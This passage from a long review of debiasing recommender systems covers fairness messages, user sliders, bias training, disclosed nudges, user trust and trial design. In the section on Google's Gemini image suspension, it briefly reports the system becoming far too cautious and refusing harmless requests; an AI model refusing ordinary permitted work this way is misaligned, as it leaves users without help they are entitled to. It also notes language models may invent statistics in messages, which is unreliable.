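The two news results may differ because of how far apart the options were. Modre and colleagues' four articles covered the same topic, while Forstner and colleagues set a favourite category against one that people avoided. If so, a message can change a close choice but not override a clear preference. The experiments also differed in their messages, countries and samples, so this is only a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that playlist labels worked best on music people already liked. A music service could easily act on it by attaching messages only to little-known songs that score almost as high for the listener as the songs they would replace.

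Other parts of the news results transfer less well. A reader who tries an unusual article gets a broader view of the subject, whereas a fairer playlist mainly benefits the artist. An appeal to self-interest may therefore work for news but fail for fairness. Music services can still appeal to listeners' interest in discovery, which participants in the playlist study by Ungruh and colleagues valued. The label "new to you" is as accurate as "under-represented" and may persuade more people.

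Descriptive norm messages, which state what most people do, are also poorly suited to career recommendations. An accurate message would remind a man that few men become nurses, which could strengthen the stereotype the designer wants to weaken.

A fairness label also affects the artist. A singer may not want a streaming service to present her work as women's music, and labelling an artist's sexual orientation could reveal something private. Services should let artists decide whether to carry such a label.

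### When to try a message, and what it may claim

A message is worth trying when the choice is easy to reverse, the recommendation is nearly as good for the user as the alternative, and the designer can show the message before the user decides. Choosing a song or an article can meet all three conditions, but a college major is too hard to reverse.

Designers should also check whether people are glad they followed the message. The review *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that persuasiveness does not necessarily correspond to a recommendation's value to the user. If a message doubles the number of people who start Ada Lind's song but nearly all the extra listeners skip it after 20 seconds, it has wasted their time and may train the system to predict that nobody will like her songs.

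The claims need evidence from the service's own records or from a source that users can check:

- **Popularity:** Give a real count or share and state who it covers. Forstner and colleagues assigned their messages at random, so "82% of readers your age" could not have been a measured fact about each article. A live service that did the same would be deceiving its users.
- **Norms:** Keep what people do separate from what they value. Modre and colleagues' participants rated diverse news as highly important, but those who saw no cue chose the target article only 8.8% of the time. "Most of our readers say they want different viewpoints" could be true of such a group, while "most of our readers choose articles like this" would be false.
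- **Under-representation:** Give the measured figure, for example "women sing 25% of the songs we recommend", and update it when the correction changes it.
- **Benefit to the artist:** "Your play supports this artist" needs a real payment or a real effect on later recommendations, and should not suggest that one play makes a large difference.
- **Fit:** "It has the slow guitar and close harmonies you often play" is a claim that listeners can test by pressing play. "You'll love it" is only a guess.

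Services that let a language model write the messages need an extra safeguard, because the model may invent a critic or a statistic. *Beyond Persuasion* (2024) proposes six strategies for conversational recommenders that base persuasion on factual information. A music service could similarly give the model a list of verified facts about each song and reject any message containing a claim that isn't on the list. For Ada Lind, the list might include only her home town, her 400 listeners and how the song sounds.

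## User controls and training

Khan and colleagues added fairness labels to songs, but the labels changed almost nobody's ranking. Instead of nudging each choice, a designer can let users set the level of fairness themselves, or teach them to judge more fairly so that they don't need nudges later.

### Fairness sliders in a music recommender

In *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) gave 42 people in the Netherlands, aged 19 to 25, a music recommender with four sliders. Participants picked ten songs they liked and then set the sliders, which all started at 50.

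| Slider | 0 means | 100 means | Average setting | Participants who called it important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Niche songs | Popular songs | 45 | About two thirds |
| Artist gender | Same gender | Diverse genders | 43 | Slightly more than half |
| Artist nationality | Same nationality | Diverse nationalities | 49 | Fewer than half |
| Genre | Same genre | Diverse genres | 22 | All but one |

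An OpenAI language model received the songs and the settings and suggested ten more. Participants listened to these and rated the system on seven-point scales. They gave it about 5 for fairness, 5.5 for their sense of control and slightly more for the value it added. They rated their experience with existing music recommenders at about 3.5.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the sliders substantially improved all three, but no participants used the same recommender without sliders. Instead, they compared a prototype they had just tried in person with their general impression of other services. The researchers also did not check whether the songs matched the settings, so a slider connected to nothing might have received similar ratings. A later study could test this by including such a dummy slider.

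Participants who rated their control higher also tended to rate the system as fairer (correlation 0.84). Neither rating measures whether neglected artists gained exposure.

The settings participants chose are less encouraging for a designer who wants fairer lists. They clearly wanted to stay within their usual genres, and on average they asked for slightly less artist gender diversity than the neutral setting. That average combines people who considered artist gender important, who often moved the slider a long way, with others who barely touched it.

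### Users who choose no correction

The main weakness of a fairness control is that people who don't want the correction can turn it off. For example, a listener who would have skipped the fairer songs one at a time can remove them all at once.

Much then depends on where the slider starts. Suppose that women sing 25% of a service's uncorrected recommendations and 40% of its corrected ones. Half of the listeners never touch the slider, 20% set it to 50% women, and 30% set it to 10%. The overall share of songs by women would be:

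- Starting from the corrected list: 0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 33%
- Starting from the uncorrected list: 0.5 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 25.5%

In the second case, the slider gives listeners a choice but leaves women artists almost where they were.

A randomised study of political news gives better evidence of what people do with such controls. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, gave half of 102 American voters a recommender that displayed the political interests and views it had inferred about them. These participants could correct both with sliders for 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes. The other half could only vote articles up or down. The sliders fed directly into each article's score:

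score = λ × predicted liking + (1 − λ) × match with the slider settings

Among people whose first recommendations were politically extreme, those with sliders were more likely to move toward moderate articles. Among people who started with moderate articles, those with sliders were somewhat more likely to move toward extreme ones. Recommendations became less politically diverse in both groups, but the drop was smaller for people with sliders who had started with a moderately diverse list. The sliders also made users more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were, but not everyone wanted a more varied list as a result.

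There is little evidence on how people use a control over time. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants, who could switch between a personalised list and one with more varied genres. Participants changed settings 248 times, an average of about 11 times each, but this count includes settings unrelated to the choice of list. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones.

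Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation, but the study covered only 1,867 recommendations. Even if these were split evenly between the lists and every click was independent, a 3.3-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.14. A small loss of clicks may still be acceptable if the varied list serves a purpose that users or artists value.

### Where a fairness control belongs

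Adjustable fairness is technically feasible. A system that reorders a finished list can change the strength of the correction at any time. Corrections made during training are harder to adjust because a new fairness level normally requires retraining the model. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) proposes a method that trains a recommender once and then offers several fairness levels, and tests the method at five levels.

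Whether users should control the debiasing correction depends on whom it protects. Control is appropriate for listeners and students because the results mostly affect them. It is a poor fit for hiring managers, since those most likely to turn the correction off are the ones it is meant to restrain. An employer should set the fairness level for the whole company and let managers disagree with recommendations about individual applicants.

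Personal settings can also undo a fairness rule that compares groups. If most women using a career recommender keep the correction and most men turn it off, the system may again suggest computer science to men more often than to women. A designer who offers this choice therefore can't promise demographic parity.

### How fair machine guidance works

Training aims to change the judgment itself. Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, built a system that uses a person's own decisions as teaching material. It works in five steps:

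1. **Collect decisions.** The person judges 100 fictional people. In one task, they play a landlord and predict which prospective tenants have high incomes. In the other, they play a lender and predict which applicants are unlikely to repay.
2. **Estimate the person's rule.** A logistic regression finds how much weight the person seems to give to each fact, such as education, occupation or race. Yang and colleagues call this the student model.
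3. **Train a fair version.** The system fits the same decisions again with a penalty for violating demographic parity. This is the teacher model.
4. **Choose practice cases.** The system looks for past decisions whose correction would move the student model closest to the teacher model.
5. **Show the difference.** The person sees five of these cases with the fairer answer, next to a display of "your criteria" and "fair criteria". They then judge 20 more people, and the system updates its models.

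In the fourth step, the system assumes that people learn as a simple machine-learning model does, by adjusting their weights a little after each mistake. If *w* is the person's current set of weights, *w\** the fair set and η the size of the adjustment, then:

w_new = w − η × (gradient of the error on the practice case)

The system picks the case whose correction would bring the user's weights closest to the fair weights, minimizing ‖w_new − w\*‖². For example, if a landlord gives education a weight of 1.0 and being White a weight of 0.8, while the fair weights are 1.2 and 0, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Correcting the landlord on one tenant would change the weights by +0.2 and −0.4, leaving a squared distance of 0.4² = 0.16. Correcting the landlord on another would change them by +0.2 and −0.1, leaving 0.7² = 0.49. The system would show the first tenant because that correction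 reduces the weight on race more.

People may not learn this way. A landlord who sees the correction might treat that one tenant as an exception, or change the whole rule at once.

### Did the practice make decisions fairer?

Yang and colleagues tested 459 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site and kept 99 who seemed biased. They randomly gave 49 of them the full guidance. The other 50 saw only their own figures, for example that they had predicted high incomes for 25.4% of White people and 12.2% of others. Both groups went through five rounds of feedback and practice, then judged another 100 profiles.

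Unfairness fell for many people in both the group given elaborate guidance and the group given two percentages, with no significant difference between the groups.

Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of either method. To enter the study, participants had to favour the privileged group by at least 3 percentage points in the first test. With about 37 White and 63 other profiles, a person who picked a fifth of the profiles at random would meet that threshold roughly a third of the time, but their average gap on a second test would be zero. Real participants did not pick at random, but any inconsistency in their answers would have a similar effect. Measuring its size would require a group that received no feedback.

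The experiment also made fairness unusually easy to achieve. The researchers told participants to select equal shares of both groups and offered $7.50 extra for meeting accuracy and fairness targets. They had also chosen profiles in which the two groups had equal shares of high earners or risky borrowers, so selecting equal shares did not conflict with accuracy. The final test came within the same session, which took 47 minutes on average. It is unclear whether anyone would judge more fairly a month later or without the instruction.

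### Reactions to being told about bias

The two groups differed more in how they thought about their decisions. People who received the guidance were more likely to say it made them reconsider fairness, and they were less confident afterward that their decisions had been fair. They also made more changes to which facts they considered important. All three differences were significant at the 5% level.

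In written answers, 19 of the 49 people in the guidance group identified a specific bias in their criteria, such as relying too much on education or job titles. Only three people in the other group did. One participant who received the guidance wrote, "I was unknowingly making biased decisions".

Percentages alone provoked more resistance. Fourteen of the 50 people who saw only their percentages objected to equalising rates between groups, and five were confident they were already fair. Several did not know how to improve except by adjusting the numbers. The instructions omitted the fact that the groups had equal shares of suitable people, so the objection to matching percentages was reasonable.

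Twenty-one of the 49 accepted the criteria suggested in the guidance after thinking about them, 11 rejected them, and four wanted to use them but couldn't work out how. Some disliked seeing race or country of origin highlighted under the label "fair criteria". Nine were left less sure of what fairness meant.

That uncertainty could be a sign of careful thought, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but doubt and new criteria do not guarantee better decisions. The researchers also saw overcorrection, where people favoured the disadvantaged group to even out their numbers. They do not report whether predictions became more accurate. An employer using such a system would need to check accuracy, since a manager can reach equal rates by picking carelessly from both groups.

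### A seven-minute video before shortlisting

The best evidence that training can change real hiring decisions comes from a study without AI recommendations. In *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a telecommunications and engineering company of about 100,000 employees. They randomly assigned all of its roughly 7,500 managers to one of three groups before anyone knew which managers would be hiring.

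One group of managers who had advertised a job received an email just before they reviewed the applications. It linked to a seven-minute video in which senior staff asked them to consider a broad range of skills, think about which perspectives their team lacked and try to hire someone from an under-represented background. Another group received a similar video about effective teams, with no mention of diversity. The rest received nothing.

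The analysis of women covers 10,433 job openings from 3,385 managers. The analyses of nationality cover about 7,500 to 7,800 openings, and "non-national" means a citizen of a different country from the one where the job was. The table compares the diversity video with no video:

| Outcome for each job opening | No video | Effect of diversity video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted at least one woman | 24.2% | +3.0 points | 0.008 |
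| Hired a woman | 16.6% | +1.6 points | 0.100 |
| Shortlisted at least one non-national | 20.1% | +2.7 points | 0.024 |
| Hired a non-national | 10.7% | +2.1 points | 0.025 |
| Shortlisted at least one female non-national | 7.4% | +2.1 points | 0.007 |
| Hired a female non-national | 2.9% | +1.2 points | 0.018 |

These effects on real decisions are modest, and the training takes a few minutes per manager. The estimates include managers who never opened the video and jobs that nobody filled. The effects sound much larger as relative increases, since 1.2 points is a 41% rise from such a low starting rate.

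The results are less certain than the p-values suggest. The effects in the table are adjusted for differences between managers and jobs, as the researchers had planned. Without that adjustment, the effect on shortlisting women is 1.6 points and no longer significant. The effect on hiring non-nationals stays about the same size (2.3 points) but also loses significance. The researchers had not planned to analyse nationality, but did so when the company could not supply data on race or ethnicity.

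It is also unclear why the video worked. The version about effective teams had no significant effect, but for most outcomes it did not differ significantly from the diversity version. The paper's estimates imply that the company recorded a viewing for only about 15% of the jobs, although its tracking may have missed some viewings. If that figure were right, watching the video would have raised the chance of shortlisting a woman by almost 20 percentage points, which seems too large an effect for a seven-minute video.

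Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may simply have complied with a request from senior leaders. The effects were larger in the company's headquarters country, where the video raised the hiring of non-nationals by 10.6 points. Managers there may have felt closer to the executives in the video, or the message may have fit local attitudes better. The study did not measure how well the new employees performed, so it can't show whether managers judged applicants more accurately.

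### An hour of training with little effect on behaviour

An earlier experiment was more disappointing. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, offered an online course to 10,983 employees of a global organisation. They randomly assigned the 3,016 who started it to either a course on bias or one on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The bias course took about an hour and included practice scenarios and an implicit-association test, like the one Wilson and colleagues gave before screening.

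At the end of the course, support for women was 0.15 standard deviations higher among people who had taken the bias course (p < 0.001), and their intentions to behave inclusively were also stronger. But the survey directly followed a lesson about bias, so some people may have given the answers they thought the organisation wanted.

The researchers then measured behaviour through workplace programmes with no visible link to the course. Employees could invite colleagues for a mentoring coffee, nominate someone for an award or offer to talk to a new recruit. The last came 14 weeks after enrolment closed. The bias course had no significant overall effect on how employees treated women in any of the three programmes.

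The bias course did affect some groups. In the United States, every five women who took it invited about one extra woman to coffee between them, mainly because they sought out senior colleagues. Attitudes changed most in groups that had been less supportive of women, but behaviour changed most in groups that were already supportive, where an employer would least need it to change.

The video and course experiments differed in content, participants and outcomes as well as timing, so timing may not be why the video succeeded and the course failed. A manager choosing a shortlist can act directly on the video's request, while an employee may have no reason to invite anyone for coffee.

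One result from the video experiment is evidence against the importance of timing. Managers received the email only for their first job opening, yet the estimated effect on shortlisting women was no weaker for later openings (5.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the first). That difference could easily be due to chance. Arslan and colleagues suggest that managers may have learned something lasting, either about the applicants they met or about what senior leaders expected.

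### Speed, persistence and goodwill

Controls, training and nudges place different demands on users:

| | Speed | Persistence | Dependence on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness control | Immediate once the user changes it | Until the user changes it again | High, except for users who keep a fair default |
| Training | Minutes to an hour before any effect | No clear decline over about six months of hiring in one experiment, few effects on behaviour in another | High, since people must pay attention and want to apply it |
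| Nudge, such as a fairer order | Immediate | As long as the design stays in place, with little known about what happens afterwards | Lower, since it also affects people who do not care about fairness |

A nudge depends less on goodwill, but a manager determined not to hire women can still skip female candidates wherever they appear in the ranking. Training has the advantage that it could also improve decisions made without software, such as those in face-to-face interviews.

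Designers can also combine these methods. A music service could start everyone with the fairer list and add a slider, so that listeners who object could adjust it while the service kept most of the benefit from those who don't mind. An employer could send a short video just before managers open a corrected shortlist. None of these experiments tested the video and shortlist together, and the combination could increase over-reliance, because a manager who has just heard an executive ask for more diverse teams may accept a weak recommendation to comply. The employer should therefore send the video to a random half of its managers and compare how often each half accepts suitable and unsuitable applicants.

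## Keeping users' trust

Operators can see within days whether users accept debiased recommendations, but may take months to notice that users trust the service less or have stopped using it. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest such a risk. Students were slightly less willing to reuse the debiased career recommender, though the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found a parole tool less usable when it included bias charts.

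### Trust, satisfaction and willingness to return

Trust in a system is a user's willingness to rely on it when she can't check its advice herself. It differs from satisfaction with the current recommendations and from willingness to return. A student may like all three majors on her list and still suspect the university of steering her. A listener may keep using a music service she distrusts because her playlists are there.

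Researchers usually measure all three by asking how far people agree with a statement, but behaviour can be a useful check:

| | Example of a survey statement | Behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | "I can rely on this system when I don't know the options" | The user follows good suggestions she can't judge in advance |
| Satisfaction with the list | "I am happy with the books I chose" | She keeps the books and reads them |
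| Willingness to return | "I would use this app again" | She opens the app again in later months |

*Beyond the comfort zone* (Alves, 2023) describes ResQue, a common questionnaire that arranges users' judgments of a recommender system in four levels. Perceived qualities of the recommendations, such as accuracy, shape beliefs about the system, such as its usefulness. Those beliefs shape satisfaction and trust, which shape the intention to use the system again. In Alves's data from a book app, perceived accuracy had the strongest links to perceived usefulness and transparency. However, users answered all the questions in one sitting, so the links could partly reflect their overall feeling about the app.

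Designers should want users to trust the system about as much as its advice deserves, so a higher trust score is not always an improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues found that an explanation can make an AI seem fairer without changing its recommendations.

### Directing 1,064 readers to unfamiliar genres

*Digitally nudging users to explore off-profile recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of how a nudge affects users' opinions of a recommender. The researchers wanted readers to try genres outside their usual tastes, and did not try to correct a disparity between groups of authors or readers.

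They recruited 1,064 users of a Brazilian book-recommendation site, more than 90% of them women. Each user chose her favourite genres from a list of six. An app then showed her 24 books, alternating between her favourite genres and the others, and suggested that she put three to five on a reading list. For a random 520 users, every book from an unfamiliar genre carried one of four messages:

- A count of recent users who had saved the book, such as "Favorited 36 times today"
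- The share of readers who liked it, such as "90% liked this book"
- A sign of outside success, such as "Netflix will adapt this book"
- A celebrity's endorsement, such as "Recommended by Stephen King"

The other 544 users saw the same kind of list without messages.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Books saved per user | 4.54 | 4.64 |
| Books saved from unfamiliar genres | 1.38 | 1.68 |
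| Users who saved at least one such book | 74.8% | 84.6% |
| Average time spent choosing | 4.2 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The messages raised the number of unfamiliar books per user by 0.30, or 22% (p < 0.001). The total number of books barely changed, so most of these replaced books from a favourite genre.

Alves and colleagues report only the combined effect of the four messages. Each type always appeared at the same positions in the list, so comparing types would not separate the effect of the message from that of its position. In a first look at the data, celebrity endorsements seemed somewhat less effective than the others.

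### How much did satisfaction fall?

After choosing, 762 of the users answered 12 questions on a five-point scale. The questions covered satisfaction and willingness to return, but none asked about trust. These are the answers that matter most here:

| Statement, in short | No messages | Messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendations matched my interests | 4.24 | 4.06 | 0.095 |
| I understood why I got them | 4.18 | 4.03 | 0.025 |
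| I am satisfied with the books I chose | 4.19 | 4.05 | 0.007 |
| I am satisfied with the app | 4.25 | 4.10 | 0.029 |
| I would use the app again | 4.48 | 4.31 | 0.017 |
| I am eager to read the books I chose | 4.37 | 4.32 | 0.004 |

Alves and colleagues conclude that nudges work in the short run but may put people off the system later. The drops are small, at most 0.18 points, and all the averages in the table stay above 4. The drops are also less certain than they appear from the p-values. With 12 questions, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only eagerness to read comes close to that, and it fell the least. Its result is hard to interpret because a t-test calculated from the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.47. For willingness to use the app again, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.01, close to the reported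 figure. The drop in willingness is therefore the more believable warning, and ten of the 12 averages moved in the unfavourable direction.

The study can't show whether readers disliked the messages or the books. Readers who saw the messages ended up with more books from genres they had not chosen, which could lower satisfaction even if they did not mind the messages. Nobody mentioned the messages in the written comments. A designer could separate the two causes by asking readers about each saved book and comparing only the answers about books from their favourite genres.

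The design was also extreme, because half of the books carried a message. The researchers recommend using fewer nudges but did not test this. One of the four messages would be unacceptable in a real service because the researchers invented its counts of recent users.

Even a small loss of users can cancel the benefit of a nudge. If each visit works as it did in this study, a nudged user saves 1.68 unfamiliar books per visit instead of 1.38. The nudge then increases the total only as long as the number of visits falls by less than:

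1 − 1.38 / 1.68 = 18%

Nobody knows how many visits a service would lose if users' stated willingness to return dropped by 0.17 points. A service that wants more exposure for neglected authors would have to count visits as well as choices.

### Students who felt that fairness could be manipulative

The readers in the book study knew they were testing a recommender, but the app did not explain why it promoted unfamiliar genres. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at an American university, half of them from computing-related fields. They asked the students what they would want to know about recommenders that give more exposure to neglected sellers, artists or borrowers.

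Very few of the students had ever considered whether a recommender treats these people fairly. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them. The interviewers then turned to Kiva, a non-profit site where people lend small sums to borrowers who lack access to banks, and asked how it should explain a recommender that promoted underfunded borrowers.

Some students worried about manipulation. One called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted Kiva to say briefly that it had changed the list, then show the whole list without singling out any borrower. Several wanted to know about the correction so they could choose between fairness and personalisation themselves. Others were more interested in the reasons, such as why borrowers in one region get so little funding and what a loan there would achieve.

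Sonboli and colleagues drew three recommendations for explanations from the interviews. An explanation should define the fairness goal, give the organisation's reason for pursuing it, and leave the decision to the user without nudging her, even toward a fair choice. For Kiva, it might read:

"We move borrowers from underfunded regions up this list because lenders seldom see them. You can switch to a list based only on your past loans."

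The advice against nudging is hard to follow completely, since Kiva has to list somebody first. Even the student's proposal would keep the reordered list and drop only the extra emphasis. A designer can read the advice as a limit on pressure, and so reorder the list and tell users about it without adding a message that makes the other choice feel selfish.

Thirty interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers also warn that students may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, especially about a charity. The students never used a corrected recommender, so it is unknown whether the explanation would have kept their trust.

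### Does telling people about a nudge weaken it?

Designers may fear that users will resist a nudge once they know about it. Most of the evidence on this concerns defaults. In a 2015 experiment reported in *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked several hundred Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating which treatments they would want if they were dying and unable to speak for themselves. The form came with answers already ticked, which favoured comfort for a random half of the participants and prolonging life for the rest.

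Some participants learned about the ticked answers before filling in the form. The others learned afterwards, and everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes:

| | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing without a warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
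| Choosing after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Warned afterwards, choosing again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still had an effect despite the warning, as Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise, but the estimated effect fell by more than two fifths. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 100 to 130 people each, so chance could easily account for the drop, and the results are equally consistent with a large loss or none. The default made no difference to the broader question of whether to put comfort or a longer life first. About 80% of participants chose comfort whichever option was the default, presumably because they had already made up their minds.

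The warning also differed from one that a fair recommender would give. It told people that others had received the opposite default, so nobody could take the pre-ticked answers as expert advice. A career service would instead say that it had promoted engineering on purpose, which students might find more persuasive or more irritating.

A 2018 laboratory experiment led by Hendrik Bruns came closer to this situation because the nudge had a social purpose and the choice involved real money. Each of 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg received 10 euros and could give some of it to a fund that buys and cancels carbon emission permits. Some saw a default donation of 8 euros. Others saw the same default with a note that it might influence them, a note that it was meant to encourage higher donations, or both notes.

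Students gave more with the default than without it, whether or not they saw a note (p-values from below 0.001 to 0.046). None of the notes significantly changed the default's effect, and there was no sign that they made students angrier or more protective of their freedom. But a moderate drop in donations caused by a note could have gone undetected. The comparison between the plain default and the one with a note about its influence had a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 1.15 euros, which is about 41% of the average donation across all groups (2.78 euros).

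*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

Telling people about a default does not usually seem to ruin its effect, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that disclosure strengthens a nudge. Small studies with unfavourable results may have gone unpublished, and different corrections for this gave estimates of −0.09, −0.04 and 0.40. In some experiments, the disclosure asked participants to help the researchers, which is itself a nudge. The advantage of disclosure also disappeared among experiments that included a group without any nudge.

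Disclosing the nudge did not clearly improve people's opinions of whoever had set it. Opinions were 0.13 standard deviations more favourable with disclosure, but the interval (−0.01 to 0.27) includes zero. Disclosure may therefore do little to improve users' immediate opinion of a designer, and the stronger reasons for it are ethical and, for some platforms, legal.

In the analysis, 88% of the comparisons involved defaults. Only two studies took place in the field, both about food, and in those disclosure made almost no difference (0.02). Reordering a list works partly because people don't look far down it, and a short notice is unlikely to change that habit. This is a reason to expect fair ranking to keep working when it is disclosed, but that needs to be tested directly.

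### Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by a Google senior vice president, explains what happened. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity.

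The correction went wrong because the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, such as those about a specific type of person or a historical setting. The system had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan calls the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong". Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in a note to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

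The Gemini episode does not prove that secret corrections destroy trust, though critics can easily read it that way. In his post, Raghavan explains the tuning after the fact and does not mention any earlier notice to users. But Google blames the errors, and a notice would not have prevented them. If Gemini had told users at launch, "If you don't specify who should be in a picture, we show a range of people," someone who asked for a medieval English king and got an implausible one would have known why, but the picture would still have been wrong.

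Keeping a correction secret could harm trust even if the correction worked perfectly, because users who discovered it might wonder what else the company had changed. The Gemini case can't show how large that harm is, because users encountered the correction and its errors at the same time, and neither source reports measuring trust before and after. The case does support testing where a correction should stop. Both Google statements promise more testing, and the measures Pichai lists include better launch processes but not notifying users.

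Debiasing could also lead a career recommender to ignore what a user asked for. A woman who asks "What should I study?" has not named a field, so a correction can reasonably widen her options. If she asks for the best nursing schools nearby, a list of engineering courses would not answer her question. Designers should test open and specific requests separately, using many of each. Even if a correction makes no mistakes in 300 specific requests, its true error rate could be as high as about 1% (3/300). For a service that receives a million such requests a day, that would mean up to about 10,000 wrong answers daily.

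### Design rules

1. Say what the correction does and why, in a sentence or two that users see before they choose. The students whom Sonboli and colleagues interviewed asked for this, and the experiments on defaults suggest that it will seldom cost much acceptance.
2. Let advised users switch to the uncorrected list. The evidence is again what students said they wanted, so the designer should count how many people switch. Hiring managers should not get this choice, for the reasons given in the section on user controls.
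3. Attach messages to a few items at most. Readers in the book study were less willing to return when half the list carried messages, although nobody has yet tested a smaller share.
4. Before launch, look for requests to which the correction should not apply. Google had to withdraw a feature because its correction did not recognise them.
5. Ask about trust, satisfaction and willingness to return in separate questions, and compare the answers with later visits. The book study had no question about trust and did not follow its users after the experiment.

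Nobody appears to have tracked users' trust in a debiased recommender over months. The closest evidence comes from studies of nudges unrelated to fairness. Alves and colleagues cite a music study in which the effect of a default genre faded quickly, though listeners' tastes moved somewhat toward that genre, and a year-long study in which a nudge led people to choose stronger passwords. It is therefore unknown whether users get used to a disclosed correction or slowly tire of it, and how long they take to trust one again after it visibly fails.

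## Testing a nudge on real decisions

Most of the experiments described so far measured stated preferences or low-stakes choices, so a designer who wants to know whether a nudge works on her own users has to run a trial. Suppose a university's debiased recommender suggests introductory courses to undecided first-year students. The university wants to add a short video preview to each suggestion, hoping that more students will try a suggested course.

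### A trial in six steps

1. Name the decision. Here it is whether a student enrols in a suggested course and is still enrolled four weeks later. A click on the preview doesn't count.
2. Randomise by person. Assign each student to one version and keep her on it. If the version changed with every visit, a student who watched a preview on Monday would still remember it on Tuesday, when the trial counted her as not nudged.
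3. Keep one arm (a group that gets the same version) with the corrected list and no nudge. Suppose the university compared only the old list with the corrected list plus previews, and acceptance was 37% for both. The correction might have cost nine points that the previews won back, or neither might have had any effect.
4. Fix the outcomes in advance. Write down the main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis, and publish the plan.
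5. Follow users over time, in this case at least into the next term.
6. Set a rule for stopping. Give the sample size at which the trial ends, and a level of harm, such as a certain rise in wrong acceptances, at which it ends early.

Even professional teams often leave gaps in their plans. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, compared 32 plans from a US government behavioural science team with the final reports. Twenty-eight of the plans gave no sample size. Twenty-nine included secondary analyses, but 13 of the corresponding reports omitted them. These gaps left room for manipulated results, though the researchers stress that they don't prove anyone manipulated them.

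Without a stated sample size, researchers can stop when the results look good. If a designer checks after each fifth of the data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a useless nudge will appear to work about 14% of the time instead of 5%. She can look five times and keep that rate near 5% if she requires p < 0.016 at each look.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Course recommender | Hiring tool |
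|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Share of suggested courses in which students enrol | Share of recommended applicants whom managers interview |
| Gap between groups | Difference between all women and all men in engineering enrolment | Difference between the shares of female and male applicants hired |
| Decision quality | Share of accepted and declined suggestions that independent advisers consider the right choice | Share of decisions that an independent panel considers correct |
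| Rejection of wrong recommendations | Share of unsuitable suggestions that students decline | Share of unsuitable recommended applicants whom managers turn down |
| Return use | Visits in the next term | Use of the tool for later vacancies |

To measure decision quality, the designer has to know which recommendations were wrong, and she can't learn this from users' choices. A student who declines a course, for example, never finds out whether it would have suited her. Two academic advisers could instead rate a random sample of recommendations against each student's full record, without knowing which experimental group the student was in or whether she accepted the recommendation.

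A trial should measure acceptance and the gap between groups separately, because one can change without the other. In a simplified example, each arm has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the corrected recommender suggests engineering to 200 of each, and nobody else enrols in engineering.

| | No nudge | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Women who accept (of 200) | 40 | 80 |
| Men who accept (of 200) | 80 | 120 |
| Acceptance | 30% | 50% |
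| Share of all women who enrol | 4% | 8% |
| Share of all men who enrol | 8% | 12% |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |

With the nudge, acceptance rises by 20 points, but the gap between men's and women's enrolment stays at four points. The ratio does shrink, as men go from twice as likely as women to enrol to one and a half times as likely. A designer who has not decided in advance whether to measure the gap in points or as a ratio could therefore report either success or failure. For hiring tools, the designer should also calculate the gap for each type of job, since some employers offset a gap in one type with an opposite gap in another.

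### A trial that moved two gaps at once

In *Does Information on Past Choices Affect Diversity in Hiring and Promotions?*, Flory, Leibbrandt and Stoddard tested a nudge on real hiring at a large American manufacturer. When a manager had a vacancy, the company's usual emails included a link to a web page. In the nudge groups, the page showed the share of women and non-white people among the manager's own past hires and promotions, and some versions also showed figures for other managers. The control group's page gave a neutral fact about hiring at the company.

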